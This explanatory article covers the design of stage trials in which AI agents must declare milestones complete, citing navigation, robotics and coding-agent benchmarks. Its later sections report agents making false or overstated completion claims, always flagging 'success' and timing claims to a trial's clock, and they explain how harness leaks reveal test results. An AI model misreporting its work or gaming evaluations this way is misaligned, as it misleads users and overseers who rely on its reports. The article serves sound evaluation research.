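# Stage trials in which the AI agent must declare each milestone complete

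## Stage trials and who decides that a stage is finished

A stage trial tests an AI agent on one part of a long task, starting from a point where the earlier parts are already complete. Evaluators use stage trials when an agent finishes the whole task too rarely for them to measure its success rate directly. An agent is a language model or another learned policy that acts in an environment over many steps. A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that prompts it repeatedly, gives it tools such as a command line, carries out the actions it writes and returns the results. Testing an agent always tests both the model and the scaffold, which *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) treats as one composite system.

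The test harness, which is the evaluator's own software, often decides when a stage is over. It monitors the environment and ends the trial as soon as the goal is met. Alternatively, the agent decides and must declare that it has finished, which it can get wrong. The same agent can have different success rates on the same stage under the two designs, because only the second requires it to recognize that it has succeeded.

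### Why evaluators split long tasks

Rare success matters in safety work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an "inability argument", the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (2024) explains what such an argument requires. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone might use the system to cause an unacceptable outcome, then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out the plan could also do. The developer must show that the system fails these tasks even after training aimed at passing them. An agent that occasionally succeeds is a problem for this argument because it is hard to distinguish from one that always fails.

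An agent that rarely succeeds can look the same as one that never does. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average. At a hypothetical rate of one in a thousand, that means a thousand runs, each of which may last hours. An evaluator who stops after a hundred runs has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no success, while a user who tries a thousand times has a 63 percent chance of at least one.

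Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their milestone method cuts the task at milestones, intermediate states that every successful run is assumed to pass through and that an evaluator can check. Højmark and colleagues give it in a simplified form. Write M₁ for the event that the agent meets the first milestone, M₂ for the second and so on up to Mₙ, which completes the task, and read the upright bar as "given":

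P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

The evaluator estimates the agent's chance of passing each stage by running many trials of that stage alone, then multiplies the results. Suppose a task has three stages and the agent passes each one 10 percent of the time. Its chance of passing all three is one in a thousand, but the first success at each stage takes ten trials on average, or thirty in all, and each trial covers only part of the task.

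The product also varies less than a success rate measured on whole-task runs. With N runs of the whole task, the variance of the measured success rate is p(1 − p)/N. With N trials at each milestone, Højmark and colleagues derive a variance of p² × Σ(1/pᵢ − 1)/N for the product, where pᵢ is the success rate at milestone i and the sum runs over all the milestones. This is a good approximation when N is large, and it never exceeds the whole-task variance. In the three-stage example it is 37 times smaller. Intuitively, this is because about ninety of a hundred whole-task runs would end at the first stage and give no information about the third.

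All this assumes that the agent can solve the task only by meeting every milestone in the given order. Many tasks can be solved in other ways, and the product tended to be too low for such tasks in the experiments of Højmark and colleagues.

### Where a stage trial begins

To estimate P(M₂ | M₁), an evaluator must put the agent in a prepared start state, where M₁ already holds. Højmark and colleagues describe two ways to produce one. The evaluator can follow a "golden" solution written by a human up to the milestone, or pick at random from the agent's own earlier runs that got that far. The choice matters because the formula conditions only on the milestone having been met, and two computers can both satisfy "the program is installed" while one of them also holds three half-finished configuration files from a previous attempt. A human's solution will usually leave a tidier machine than the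 agent's own runs, which leave the kind of mess the agent would really have to work in.

Software tasks are well suited to stage trials. *SUPER* (2024), a benchmark in which agents set up and run code from research repositories, takes an expert's complete solution and removes one part, such as the lines that repair a broken dependency. The harness runs everything before the gap, and the agent must supply the missing part.

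*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a more recent treatment of the same idea, calls for evaluators to fix the whole starting position in advance, including the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, any information the evaluator reveals to it and its budget for the stage. It also calls for every stage to have an acceptance condition, such as "pass the integration tests", instead of a set number of turns or tool calls.

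### A web service in three stages

The following example is invented and harmless. An agent has to set up a small note-keeping service on a Linux machine so that other people can use it over the network and their notes are still there after a reboot. An evaluator might divide the job like this:

| Stage | Prepared start state | Milestone | How the harness checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fresh machine | The service is present on the machine | It runs the program and looks for a version number |
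| 2 | The service is present but switched off | The service answers requests | It asks for the start page from a second machine |
| 3 | The service is running and answers requests | Notes survive a restart | On a copy of the machine, it saves a note, reboots and reads the note back |

The last column lists the completion test, which the evaluator uses to check whether the milestone's condition holds. The agent does not see this test.

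In one trial of stage 2, the agent switches the service on. By default, the service accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so when the harness requests the start page from the second machine, it gets nothing. The agent reads the configuration file, changes the address on which the service listens and restarts the service. The restart command prints no output. The harness, which repeats its request after every command, now receives the start page, stops the trial and records a success.

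At that moment the agent had last seen an empty line. Perhaps it was about to request the page and would have recognised that the job was done. It may equally have been working through a list of guesses, with the firewall next and then a different port, and would have undone the repair two commands later. We can't tell which from the log, because the harness ended the trial before the agent had to show whether it knew the job was done.

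In the full task, nobody steps in at that point, so the agent has to recognize for itself that the service now answers, leave the configuration alone and move on to storage. Testing stage 3 separately doesn't test this ability either, because the trial starts on a machine where the service already works, and the instructions will normally include that fact. The evaluator therefore supplies the same knowledge at the end of one stage and the start of the next, then multiplies two success rates, neither of which measures whether the agent can work it out alone.

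### The usual forms of oracle termination

Oracle termination means using the completion test's result to end a stage or to tell the agent that it has finished. An oracle here is a source of true answers that the agent would not have outside the trial. Oracle termination has three common forms.

The simplest method is to stop the run, as in the trial above. In some early work on robot navigation, the episode ended and counted as a success once the robot came close enough to its destination.

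A second form keeps the run going but changes the instruction. *CALVIN* (2021), a benchmark for simulated robot arms, gives the robot five instructions in a row, such as "open drawer" followed by "push block in drawer". The next instruction arrives only when the simulator's own record of the scene shows that the robot has carried out the current one, so the robot never needs to judge whether the drawer is open far enough. *MAST-VLA* (2026) still follows the standard CALVIN protocol, in which each attempt runs until the "task oracle" detects success or 360 steps have passed.

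A new instruction alone does not always show whether the agent's last answer was right. In *Cybench* (2024), a set of cybersecurity exercises for language models, the agent works through a series of questions and can submit one answer to each. It then receives the next question, whether its answer was right or wrong.

The third form is easier to miss because the agent does announce that it has finished, but the harness then indicates whether it was right. *ReAct Agent*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), documents the standard agent in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. This agent works until it calls a tool named submit, and by default it gets one attempt. If the evaluator allows several, the software scores each submission and lets the agent continue after a wrong one. The agent can therefore submit a guess and use the result to check it. UK AISI defends the option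 because it often resembles real work, where an engineer fixing a bug also runs the tests, sees them fail and tries again. That defence is fair when the tests would exist outside the evaluation, but it doesn't cover feedback that only the evaluator could give.

The milestone method does not require any of these forms. In Højmark and colleagues' trials, a stage ended when the agent submitted an answer at a point named in the prompt. Whole-task tests also often let the agent decide when to stop. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), an episode lasts until the agent calls a finish function or reaches its step limit, and the evaluator scores the result only after that. If an evaluator splits such a task into oracle-terminated stages, the agent no longer has to decide when it is finished.

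### The DONE rule in robot navigation

Navigation researchers argued about this well before language-model agents were common. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) built a task in which an agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings and must choose to end the episode once it has identified the goal. They regarded stopping as part of the task because it demonstrated understanding and left the agent free to do something else at the goal afterwards. They acknowledged that other recent navigation work did not train agents to stop. To separate recognising the goal from getting there, they reported a second score under an "oracle" stopping rule, which treats the agent as if it had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal.

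The following year, a working group on methods in navigation research made the requirement a general recommendation. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) advised against ending an episode because the agent has come near its goal, since this does not test whether the agent understood that it had arrived. The agent, they wrote, "must not merely stumble upon the goal". They proposed a special action, DONE, to signal that the agent is ready for evaluation. Evaluators would judge the agent's position at that moment, even if an earlier position was better, and an agent that reached the goal but never issued DONE would fail.

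This strict rule gives the same zero to an agent that stood at the goal for a minute without noticing and to one that never left the first room. Readers can tell these failures apart when evaluators also report the oracle score from the 2017 paper.

The rule did not become universal either. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks for embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body. In some, such as BEHAVIOR-1K, only the evaluator's side ends an episode. Others, such as ALFRED, give the agent a stop action that carries no report and counts only as part of a single success score. The paper's own framework, VIGIL, requires a report at the end of every episode, checks it against the hidden state of a simulated house and scores the state of the house separately. The agent sees images from its own viewpoint and gets no confirmation that any action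 worked. Chen and colleagues call this lack of confirmation essential, because an agent that received such signals could produce a correct report by repeating them. *CodeActionBench* (2026) has a similar rule for language models that control robot arms by writing code. The agent calls a function named done and states whether it believes it succeeded, with no access to the verifier's verdict.

### The self-declared trial

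A self-declared trial applies the DONE rule to a stage trial. The agent begins from a prepared start state and works on one milestone without oracle termination. It must make a declaration, which is an explicit statement that it has met the milestone or is giving up. The completion test runs where the agent cannot see it, and the evaluator also records whether the condition held at any moment of the trial. If it did, the milestone counts as attained, whatever the agent declared. No published evaluation of dangerous capabilities appears to use this full design, and the closest designs are the robotics benchmarks just described.

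The evaluator keeps three scores. A verified completion is a declaration of success made while the completion test is true. In stage 2 of the web-service task, for example, the agent announces that the service answers requests, and the second machine does receive the start page. A false claim is a declaration of success made while the test is false, as when the agent switches the service on, sees no error message and reports success although nobody outside the machine can connect. A missed success is a trial in which the agent reached the milestone but did not then correctly declare success. The agent that repaired the listening address, saw an empty line and went on to change the port until its budget ran out would count as a missed success. A harness with oracle termination would have given it full credit.

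## How much a supplied stop signal changes measured success

Navigation researchers measure the value of a perfect stop signal in two ways. They can let the agent end its own runs, then count every run that passed through the goal as a success. Or they can prevent the agent from ending runs and have the simulator stop them at the goal. For one navigation policy tested in 2026, the first method added 8.6 percentage points to the success rate and the second added 18.9. Most of the difference comes from runs that the agent had ended before reaching the goal, which the first method still counts as failures.

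### Credit after the run

In 2017, Anderson, Wu and colleagues reported an oracle score, now usually called the oracle success rate, for their Room-to-Room benchmark. It gives credit after the run, based on the agent's whole path. The ordinary success rate, which is still the field's usual definition of success, depends only on where the agent ended up. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode as lasting until the agent issues a stop action or runs out of steps, with success judged by the agent's final position.

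Applied to a stage trial, the oracle success rate is the share of runs that reached the goal, whether or not the agent declared it complete. Subtracting the ordinary success rate gives the share of missed successes.

This difference varies widely between systems. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) compiles both rates for more than twenty systems on a version of Room-to-Room in which the agent moves in steps of 25 centimetres and must stop within 3 metres of the goal. For Efficient-VLN v2, one of the strongest, the oracle rate is 78.2 percent and the ordinary rate 73.2 percent, a difference of 5 points. For CA-Nav, which prompts a language model without training it on the task, the oracle rate is 48.0 percent, nearly double the ordinary rate of 25.3 percent.

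CA-Nav's oracle rate does not show that it navigates well and only fails to notice when it has reached the goal, because the rate can reward wandering. Every extra metre gives the agent another chance of passing near the goal, and once it has done so it cannot lose the credit. An agent that ignored its directions and toured the whole building would score 100 percent if its step budget were large enough. A software agent could earn credit in the same way by trying one network setting after another until the web service happened to work.

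CA-Nav does seem to take long paths. Karim and colleagues also report a score that multiplies each success by the shortest route's length divided by the length of the agent's path. Dividing that score by the success rate gives the average efficiency of successful runs, which is 43 percent for CA-Nav and 92 percent for AlphaNav, Karim and colleagues' own policy. Some of CA-Nav's 22.7 extra points therefore probably reflect how much ground it covered.

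A similar pattern appeared during AlphaNav's development. Karim and colleagues made the policy more reluctant to stop and changed which earlier camera images it kept in memory. The policy's success rate rose by 4.2 points and its oracle success rate by 8.5, so about half of the additional runs that reached the goal did not end there.

### Stopping the run at the goal

AlphaNav is a small policy built on a model with 2 billion parameters. At each decision, it receives the written directions, the current camera image and eight earlier ones. It then outputs a direction of travel and a probability that it should stop, and ends the run when that probability exceeds 0.9. Karim and colleagues trained it three times from different random starting points and tested each version on 1,839 routes in 11 buildings not used in training. The average success rate was 53.3 percent.

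For one of the three versions, they then replaced the learned stop signal with a perfect one. The simulator ended the run as soon as the agent was within 1.5 metres of the goal and otherwise let it continue. Nothing else about the policy changed. Success rose from 53.6 to 72.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.4 to 22.1 points for the gain.

The oracle success rate of the same version was only 62.2 percent. If the perfect signal had only stopped the agent as it passed the goal, it could not have produced more successes than that. At least 10.3 percent of all runs must therefore have succeeded under the forced stop even though the agent, when it chose when to stop, had ended them before coming within 3 metres of the goal. In those runs the agent would have falsely declared that it had arrived, but the simulator blocked the early stop, so the agent kept walking and reached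 the goal.

A forced stop halts an agent that would have kept going, and it also overrides an agent that tries to finish too soon. Credit given after the run can only make up for the agent's failure to halt.

"We used oracle termination" could describe either of two harnesses, and for AlphaNav their scores would differ by about ten points. One ends a stage when the completion test becomes true but also accepts the agent's own decision to finish early. Its score will equal the oracle success rate, because the agent behaves the same with or without the stop signal until it first succeeds. The other ignores an early declaration, or tells the agent that its answer was wrong and lets it try again, so its score can be higher. The multiple-attempt option in UK AISI's evaluation software can raise scores in the same way.

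Evaluators can measure part of the effect of a supplied stop signal without extra runs, because the hidden completion test in a self-declared trial already records whether the agent attained the milestone. To also measure the effect of overruling early declarations, they need some runs that continue after the agent says it is finished.

### Which errors a stop signal can repair

Karim and colleagues sorted the runs of all three versions by how they ended:

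| How the run ended | Share of runs | Could a perfect stop help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped within 3 metres of the goal | 53.3% | No need |
| It stopped elsewhere, after a decision within 3 metres of the goal | 8.5% | Yes, by halting it at the goal |
| It stopped without ever making a decision within 3 metres of the goal | 34.0% | Sometimes, by letting it continue |
| It never stopped | 4.2% | Only if its path led to the goal |

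Many of the runs in the 34.0 percent failed purely because of navigation errors that no stop signal could fix. An agent that has taken the wrong staircase gains nothing from being allowed to keep walking unless it later turns back. In other runs, the agent followed a sensible route but stopped halfway, and these runs account for the part of the gain that the oracle success rate misses. Even with a perfect stop signal, 27.5 percent of the tested version's runs failed.

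In the 8.5 percent of cases where the agent passed the goal and stopped somewhere else, it made both kinds of recognition error. It failed to recognize that it had reached the goal, then wrongly claimed success where it stopped.

Making the agent more or less cautious about stopping apparently would not prevent these errors. Karim and colleagues recalculated the results for lower stopping thresholds and found success rates between 51.6 and 53.3 percent for every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. Choosing the best threshold for each building in hindsight would have added only 1.1 points for the version that gained 18.9 from the perfect stop. They also retrained the policy with more emphasis on the stop decision. This roughly halved the calibration error of its probabilities, but success stayed at 53.2 percent and the agent stopped more than 5 metres from the goal as often as before.

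The policy is often confident in the wrong place. Only 55.6 percent of its stops were within 3 metres of the goal, so almost half of its declarations were false. Adjusting the threshold changes how confident the agent must be before it stops, but doesn't help it tell where it is.

The stop decision also depends heavily on the agent's memory. In a test on 300 routes, the success rate fell from 62.7 to 18.0 percent when the policy kept only four of its eight earlier images, and with none it never stopped. Part of this drop must come from the mismatch with training, where the policy always had eight. Still, an agent placed in the right spot by a prepared start state, but without its history, may lack the information it would use to recognize success.

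A further experiment separated errors of route from errors of stopping. Karim and colleagues replaced the policy's directions with perfect ones, with and without the perfect stop:

| | Agent's own stop | Perfect stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Perfect route | 84.6% | 99.7% |

Route errors lowered success more, but even when the agent was led to the goal, leaving the stop decision to it lowered success by 15.1 points. Of these results, that drop comes closest to measuring recognition alone. Other effects may be mixed in, because the perfect route was the shortest path to the goal and could differ from the route in the written directions. An agent that expects to pass a piano and doesn't see one may find it harder to judge whether it has arrived.

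An evaluator who reported only the top right cell would overstate this agent's unaided success rate by about a third.

### From one subgoal to the next

When a robot does several tasks in a row, the stop signal also determines when the next instruction arrives. An early signal leaves the current task unfinished, while a late one wastes time and may let the robot undo its work.

*GraphPoint* (Luo and Wang, 2026) describes a direct way to isolate the decision that a step is complete. Luo and Wang train a robot arm on single actions, such as putting a bowl to the right of a plate, then test it on sequences of three. The training includes no whole sequences or transitions between actions. In "self-switching", part of the policy estimates how complete the current action is from the object being moved and its target, and the system starts the next action when that estimate exceeds 0.9 twice in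 a row. In "environment-based switching", the simulator reports completion instead.

The same policy moves the arm in both cases, so any difference in success comes from the timing of the switch and its consequences. At each switch, the system opens and lifts the gripper and clears the policy's record of recent movements, so switching too early would drop whatever the arm was carrying. Luo and Wang score the share of runs that complete the first two or all three actions in order, so one bad switch at the start can make the whole sequence fail. Testing each action separately, with the simulator deciding when it ends, would not expose the robot to this risk.

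*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, compares more kinds of signal over longer chains. It contains 145 simulated tasks with between one and ten subgoals, where each subgoal means moving one object to one place. In four of the ten systems tested, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, splits the instruction into subgoals, and a trained policy that moves the arm receives them one at a time. That policy has no means of stopping by itself. Something else has to trigger the move to the next subgoal, and the benchmark compares these options:

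- A periodic trigger moves on after a fixed time. The time is the median that the robot needed for a subgoal when it had a perfect signal, so it is too short for about half of the subgoals that the robot could complete.
- A proprioceptive trigger uses the robot's sense of its own body. It moves on when the gripper opens after having been closed for a while, which usually means that the robot has put something down, though not necessarily in the right place.
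- A proprioceptive verifier waits for the same event and then asks a vision-language model whether the object is where it belongs. If the answer is no, the robot tries again.
- A privileged verifier reads the true state of the simulator and moves on when the subgoal has been complete for a short settling time. It also receives the true list of subgoals, so it doesn't depend on a model's plan.

The success rates below pool the results from the benchmark's three sets of tasks. The "whole instruction" column gives the rate when the policy received the complete instruction at once.

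| Subgoals | Whole instruction | Periodic trigger | Proprioceptive trigger | Proprioceptive verifier | Privileged verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 83.3% | 81.3% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 49.2% | 54.9% | 58.4% | 64.7% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 23.5% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 11.1% |

The perfect signal brings no benefit on tasks with one subgoal, because there is no next subgoal to switch to. With two or three subgoals, it raises success by six or seven percentage points over the proprioceptive verifier. With five, the difference is 2.8 points, or 24 successes against 18 in 216 runs, which chance could easily produce. Across tasks of all lengths, the advantage is 4.5 points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 6.6, so it is real but modest.

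Some of that advantage, though probably only a small part, could come from the true list of subgoals rather than the stop signal. The planning model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, produced a correct list for 93.1 percent of the tasks in a separate test.

The gap is small even though the same model often fails to recognize success. Shown images from the tasks, it correctly identified 96.6 percent of unfinished subgoals but only 59.4 percent of finished ones. Missing a finished subgoal is the less harmful error, because the robot wastes time on another attempt but can still continue. If the model accepts an unfinished subgoal, the system moves on and may never return to it. The triggers without verification lost between 32.6 and 43.4 percent of all subgoals this way, and the image check reduced that to 3.4 percent.

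### When the signal matters most

Execution is the bottleneck in *LADDER*'s results at five subgoals. Nearly nine out of ten runs fail even with the privileged verifier, which always correctly reports whether the current subgoal is complete. The robot often can't grasp the object, or spends so long retrying an early subgoal that it never gets to the later ones. More time would not help much, since half of the failed runs completed nothing new after the first 28 percent of their time budget.

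Better execution made a larger difference than better recognition. PSP-Agent, another system in *LADDER*, uses the same vision-language model but moves the arm with programmed motions instead of the trained policy. It wrongly marked 16.2 percent of its subgoals as complete but still finished 27.3 percent of the five-subgoal runs, more than twice as many as the privileged verifier. However, PSP-Agent had exact depth measurements from the simulator, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of its programmed motions.

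Recognizing when a subgoal is complete can affect success more when the policy executes subgoals more reliably. The three sets of tasks in *LADDER* fit this pattern. On the set where the trained policy was weakest, completing 71.9 percent of single-subgoal runs, the privileged verifier, which gives a perfect signal, beat the proprioceptive verifier by 1.3 points over all tasks. The gap was 4.3 points on the next set, where the policy completed 89.6 percent of single-subgoal runs, and 8.8 points on the last, where it completed all of them. Three sets are too few to establish a rule, and they also differ in the robot used and in details of the triggers. For instance, on the last set the privileged verifier came with a rule that let the robot put a difficult subgoal aside and return to it later.

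The privileged verifier's time limit for putting a subgoal aside could also do harm, because it had been chosen for the faster, trained policy. When the researchers replaced that policy with a slower one on the same set, the privileged verifier succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs, while VoLo, a system that checks progress with a vision-language model and revises its plan, reached 25.6 percent. A system with a perfect signal can therefore do worse than one without it, because the result also depends on how the system uses the signal.

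Even a capable executor can leave goals unmet by stopping early. PSP-Agent has instructions to look again before it ends a run. These include a two-subgoal case in which the robot stood still for 57 percent of the steps after deciding it had finished, with a third of the goals still unmet.

AlphaNav lies between these cases. It navigated well enough for a perfect stop signal to bring a large gain, but bad routes still caused more of its failures than bad stops did. The gain is likely to be largest where an agent regularly reaches the milestone but rarely recognizes it, or regularly gives up one step short. None of these experiments involved a language model working at a command line, so they don't show how large the gain would be there.

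A small gain in percentage points can also understate the effect of a supplied stop signal when the evaluator intends to multiply stage results. Suppose an agent correctly declares success in 60 percent of the trials in which it attains the milestone. If it attains the milestone 90 percent of the time, halting it at the moment of success raises its score from 54 to 90 percent. If it attains the milestone only 10 percent of the time, the score rises from 6 to 10 percent. Both scores grow by a factor of 1.67, so over three such stages the product with the supplied signal is 4.6 times the product when the agent must declare success itself, regardless of how often it attains the milestone.

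## Setting up the trial: the completion test, the declaration and what follows it

A self-declared trial takes more preparation than an ordinary stage trial because any hint from the harness can reveal that the stage is complete, which the agent is supposed to recognize on its own. The steps below use stage 2 of the web-service example, where the service is present but switched off and the agent must get it to answer requests from other machines. Published work on coding, web and navigation agents supports the steps individually. The details of the web service, including its numbers, are invented.

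### The completion test

"The service answers requests" is too loose a test, because an error page or the start page of another program on the same port would pass it. A stricter condition is that a second machine requests the start page and receives a success code and a page containing the note-keeping program's name.

For instructions such as "find a chair", *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) recommends counting a navigation run as successful only if the agent issues a stop action while standing somewhere a robot of its size could stand, within about a metre of the object and with the object in view. The stop action is the declaration, and the other conditions make up the completion test.

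A sharp boundary makes scores noisy. Batra and colleagues point out that an agent with slightly imprecise movements may stop just inside the limit on one run and just outside it on the next, so nearly identical behaviour gets opposite scores. A one-second limit on the page request would likewise give inconsistent scores to a service that takes about a second to load. The evaluator should set the limit well above normal loading times and record the measured time with the result.

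The condition must also hold for a set time. A service can answer for ten seconds after a restart and then crash because it can't write to its data folder. But if the harness tests the agent's machine for a minute, the agent may change the configuration during that time and undo a repair that would have lasted. The harness can avoid this by copying the machine after every command and running the one-minute test on the copy.

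The test should examine the machine itself, because a transcript can mislead its reader. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), five language models read transcripts of customer-service agents and judged whether each agent had completed its task. Advani scored the judges by how often they ranked a false success as more suspect than a real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 65 percent, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, which is the same error the trial has to catch in the agent.

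Before any agent runs, the evaluator tries the test on machines prepared by hand. Some should be complete and others one step short:

| State of the machine | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The service accepts outside connections and the firewall is open | True |
| The service accepts only local connections, but another program forwards outside requests to it | True |
| The service accepts only local connections | False |
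| The service accepts outside connections, but the firewall is closed | False |
| The service is reachable but returns an error page | False |
| The service returns the right page, then crashes after 20 seconds | False |

The machine with the forwarding program guards against a test that recognizes only the evaluator's own solution.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this validation. The benchmark, developed mainly at Microsoft Research, has 100 tasks in which an agent watches a simulated website and responds to an event, such as a software project reaching 2,000 stars. Automatic checks confirm that a report sent before the event fails and one sent afterwards passes. If the task also requires an action, such as applying for a job, they also confirm that the agent can't pass without taking that action.

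Those checks could not find every fault. One task asked for an alert if anyone mentioned failures in a payment system, but messages meant as irrelevant background described a broken checkout page. An agent could reasonably have raised the alert because of them. The researchers replaced the messages because an ambiguous condition makes it impossible to tell whether an agent made a false claim or read the instructions differently.

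Tests can also reject correct work. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with human-written fixes and hidden tests. In the environments they built, the human fix failed the hidden tests for 39 of 410 tasks, and they excluded those tasks. They discovered only after their first analysis that their script missed changes the agent had "staged" (marked for inclusion in the next saved version), so some patches looked empty. This error lowered the measured success of some models by up to 7 percentage points. In a trial where the agent declares each milestone complete, the same error would cause correct declarations to be scored as false.

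### Leaks

A leak is anything in the trial that reveals the completion test's result to the agent. An obvious example is a new instruction that arrives only on success, as in CALVIN, but other leaks are easy to build in by accident.

The test can leave traces. If the harness requests the start page from the second machine after every command, the service's access log will record a successful outside connection as soon as the repair works. An agent that reads the log will find this connection, which it did not make. Testing a copy of the machine solves this too.

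Messages from the scaffold also must not reveal whether the milestone has been met. When a model stops calling tools, UK AISI's standard agent encourages it to continue, or to submit if it believes it has finished. This reminder reveals nothing about the milestone as long as it depends only on what the model does. If a harness sent the reminder only while the milestone was unmet, the model could infer success when the reminders stopped.

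Even a reminder that leaks nothing can change when agents declare. In April 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a set of security exercises that runs on UK AISI's software, added one sentence about the submit tool to this message. They noted in the changelog that the addition "may bias models toward earlier submission". An evaluator should therefore settle on the wording before the first trial and use it throughout.

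The budget can also reveal when a milestone should be complete. If the reference solution takes twelve commands and the harness allows exactly twelve, an agent that sees one command remaining can guess that it should be finished by now. An agent that knows when a trial will end can also time its claim. Maldaner and colleagues describe an agent that always reports success after nine and a half minutes of a ten-minute simulation. They drew event times uniformly between 10 and 600 seconds, so on tasks that only require watching, this agent would be right about 95 percent of the time without looking at the page. A budget several times longer than the reference solution reveals less, provided it is the same in every trial.

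Simulated people can also tell the agent the test result. In the customer-service benchmark that Advani analysed, agents falsely claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of failed airline and retail runs, but in only 3 percent of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer can also check the outcome. Advani doesn't claim that the customer's checks caused the difference, because telecom is the only domain with such a customer and may differ in other ways. Still, a simulated colleague who writes that the page won't load has given the agent the test result, so the trial should include such a colleague only if the real task would.

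### The form of the declaration

The simplest way for an agent to declare a milestone complete is to stop, but stopping is often ambiguous. Agents in SentinelBench end a task by opening a contact form, which the harness treats as a claim that the event has happened. GPT-5.4 sometimes used the form to report that it had checked the chats and not found the message it was looking for. The harness recorded a premature claim, although the agent had described the situation correctly and was giving up.

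In staged work, an agent may also stop because it is waiting for instructions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the agent wrote "Stopping" after four turns, reported that it had completed the first stage of a research task and said it was ready for its next instruction. It scored zero because the task required it to continue through every stage on its own. In a trial of only the first stage, the same message might have been a correct declaration.

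A flag with two values, "milestone met" and "giving up", removes much of this ambiguity, but only if the agent uses both. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, lets agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Advani found that agents on two of the four AppWorld scaffolds always wrote "success", whatever the outcome, so their flags showed nothing about the agent's judgement. With the other two, agents sometimes wrote "fail", but 75.8 percent of the failed runs with a recorded status were still marked "success". A short pilot can show whether agents on a given scaffold ever report failure.

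Free text is a poor substitute for the flag because readers disagree about what it claims. For *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act as patient advocates, two reviewers labelled the agents' final summaries without seeing the grades. Their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When Advani automatically sorted customer-service agents' closing messages, about a fifth of the failed runs were left ambiguous.

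A flag still doesn't show what the agent believes it has finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, an agent had to update a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a software project). It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a new branch and reported "Done". But the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to the main repository. The user discovered this when the pull request still showed conflicts.

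The agent had done real work and its tests had passed, but "done" was too vague to show that the work had gone to the wrong place. Yang, He and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved, as this one did. They also checked a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent. That figure includes smaller errors, such as a wrong count of files, so it is not a rate of false completion claims. The sessions also came from developers who had volunteered their logs.

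They recommend that the agent state in each completion claim what the claim covers, the conditions under which it checked, the supporting record and what remains unverified. For the web service, the agent might write, "The milestone is met. The start page loads on port 8080. I requested it from this machine after the last restart. I have not tried another machine." If the completion test is false, the evaluator can see why the agent got it wrong, which they couldn't from "Done" alone.

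Asking for a report can change the behaviour being tested, because an agent that must cite evidence may run a check it would otherwise have skipped. A field labelled "Which other machine did you test from?" would practically reveal that the agent should test from another machine. The form should therefore use general headings, and the agent should see it at the start of every trial.

The flag alone should determine whether the declaration counts as a success claim. Otherwise an agent could hedge so heavily that no outcome would prove it wrong. Yang, He and colleagues similarly warn that a score rewarding only the absence of false claims favours leaving things out. They suggest scoring the report's accuracy separately from the task.

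The agent must also make the declaration unprompted. Yang, Xue and colleagues interrupted a coding agent when its own tests first passed and asked whether it wanted to submit. It agreed in 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, its patch already passed the hidden tests 61 to 72 percent of the time. A harness that asked "Are you finished?" after each command would measure how the agent answers that question, not when it declares completion on its own, and would also change what the agent did afterwards.

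### After the declaration

The simplest response to a declaration is to end the trial. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) uses this order in its main setting, where the agent works with visible build and test tools, decides when to submit and only then triggers the hidden evaluation. In a stage trial, this method estimates how often an agent starting from the prepared state reaches the milestone and correctly says so in its first declaration. An agent gets no credit if its first declaration is wrong, even if it would have noticed the mistake soon afterwards.

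An evaluator who wants to see how errors carry forward can acknowledge the declaration and start the next stage, whether or not the declaration is true. For example, an agent that wrongly believes its service is reachable then begins work on storage. These trials estimate performance over consecutive stages with the agent's own mistakes left in place. They don't directly estimate P(M₃ | M₂), because some agents enter stage 3 without meeting M₂.

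The evaluator can use the hidden record to pick out the runs in which M₂ actually held. Those runs start stage 3 from states that the agent produced. This helps with a concern that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) raises, that an agent's responses from prepared states may not represent its responses from states it reaches by itself. The next instruction must not confirm the agent's claim, so it could be "Next, make notes survive a restart" but not "Now that the service is reachable, make notes survive a restart."

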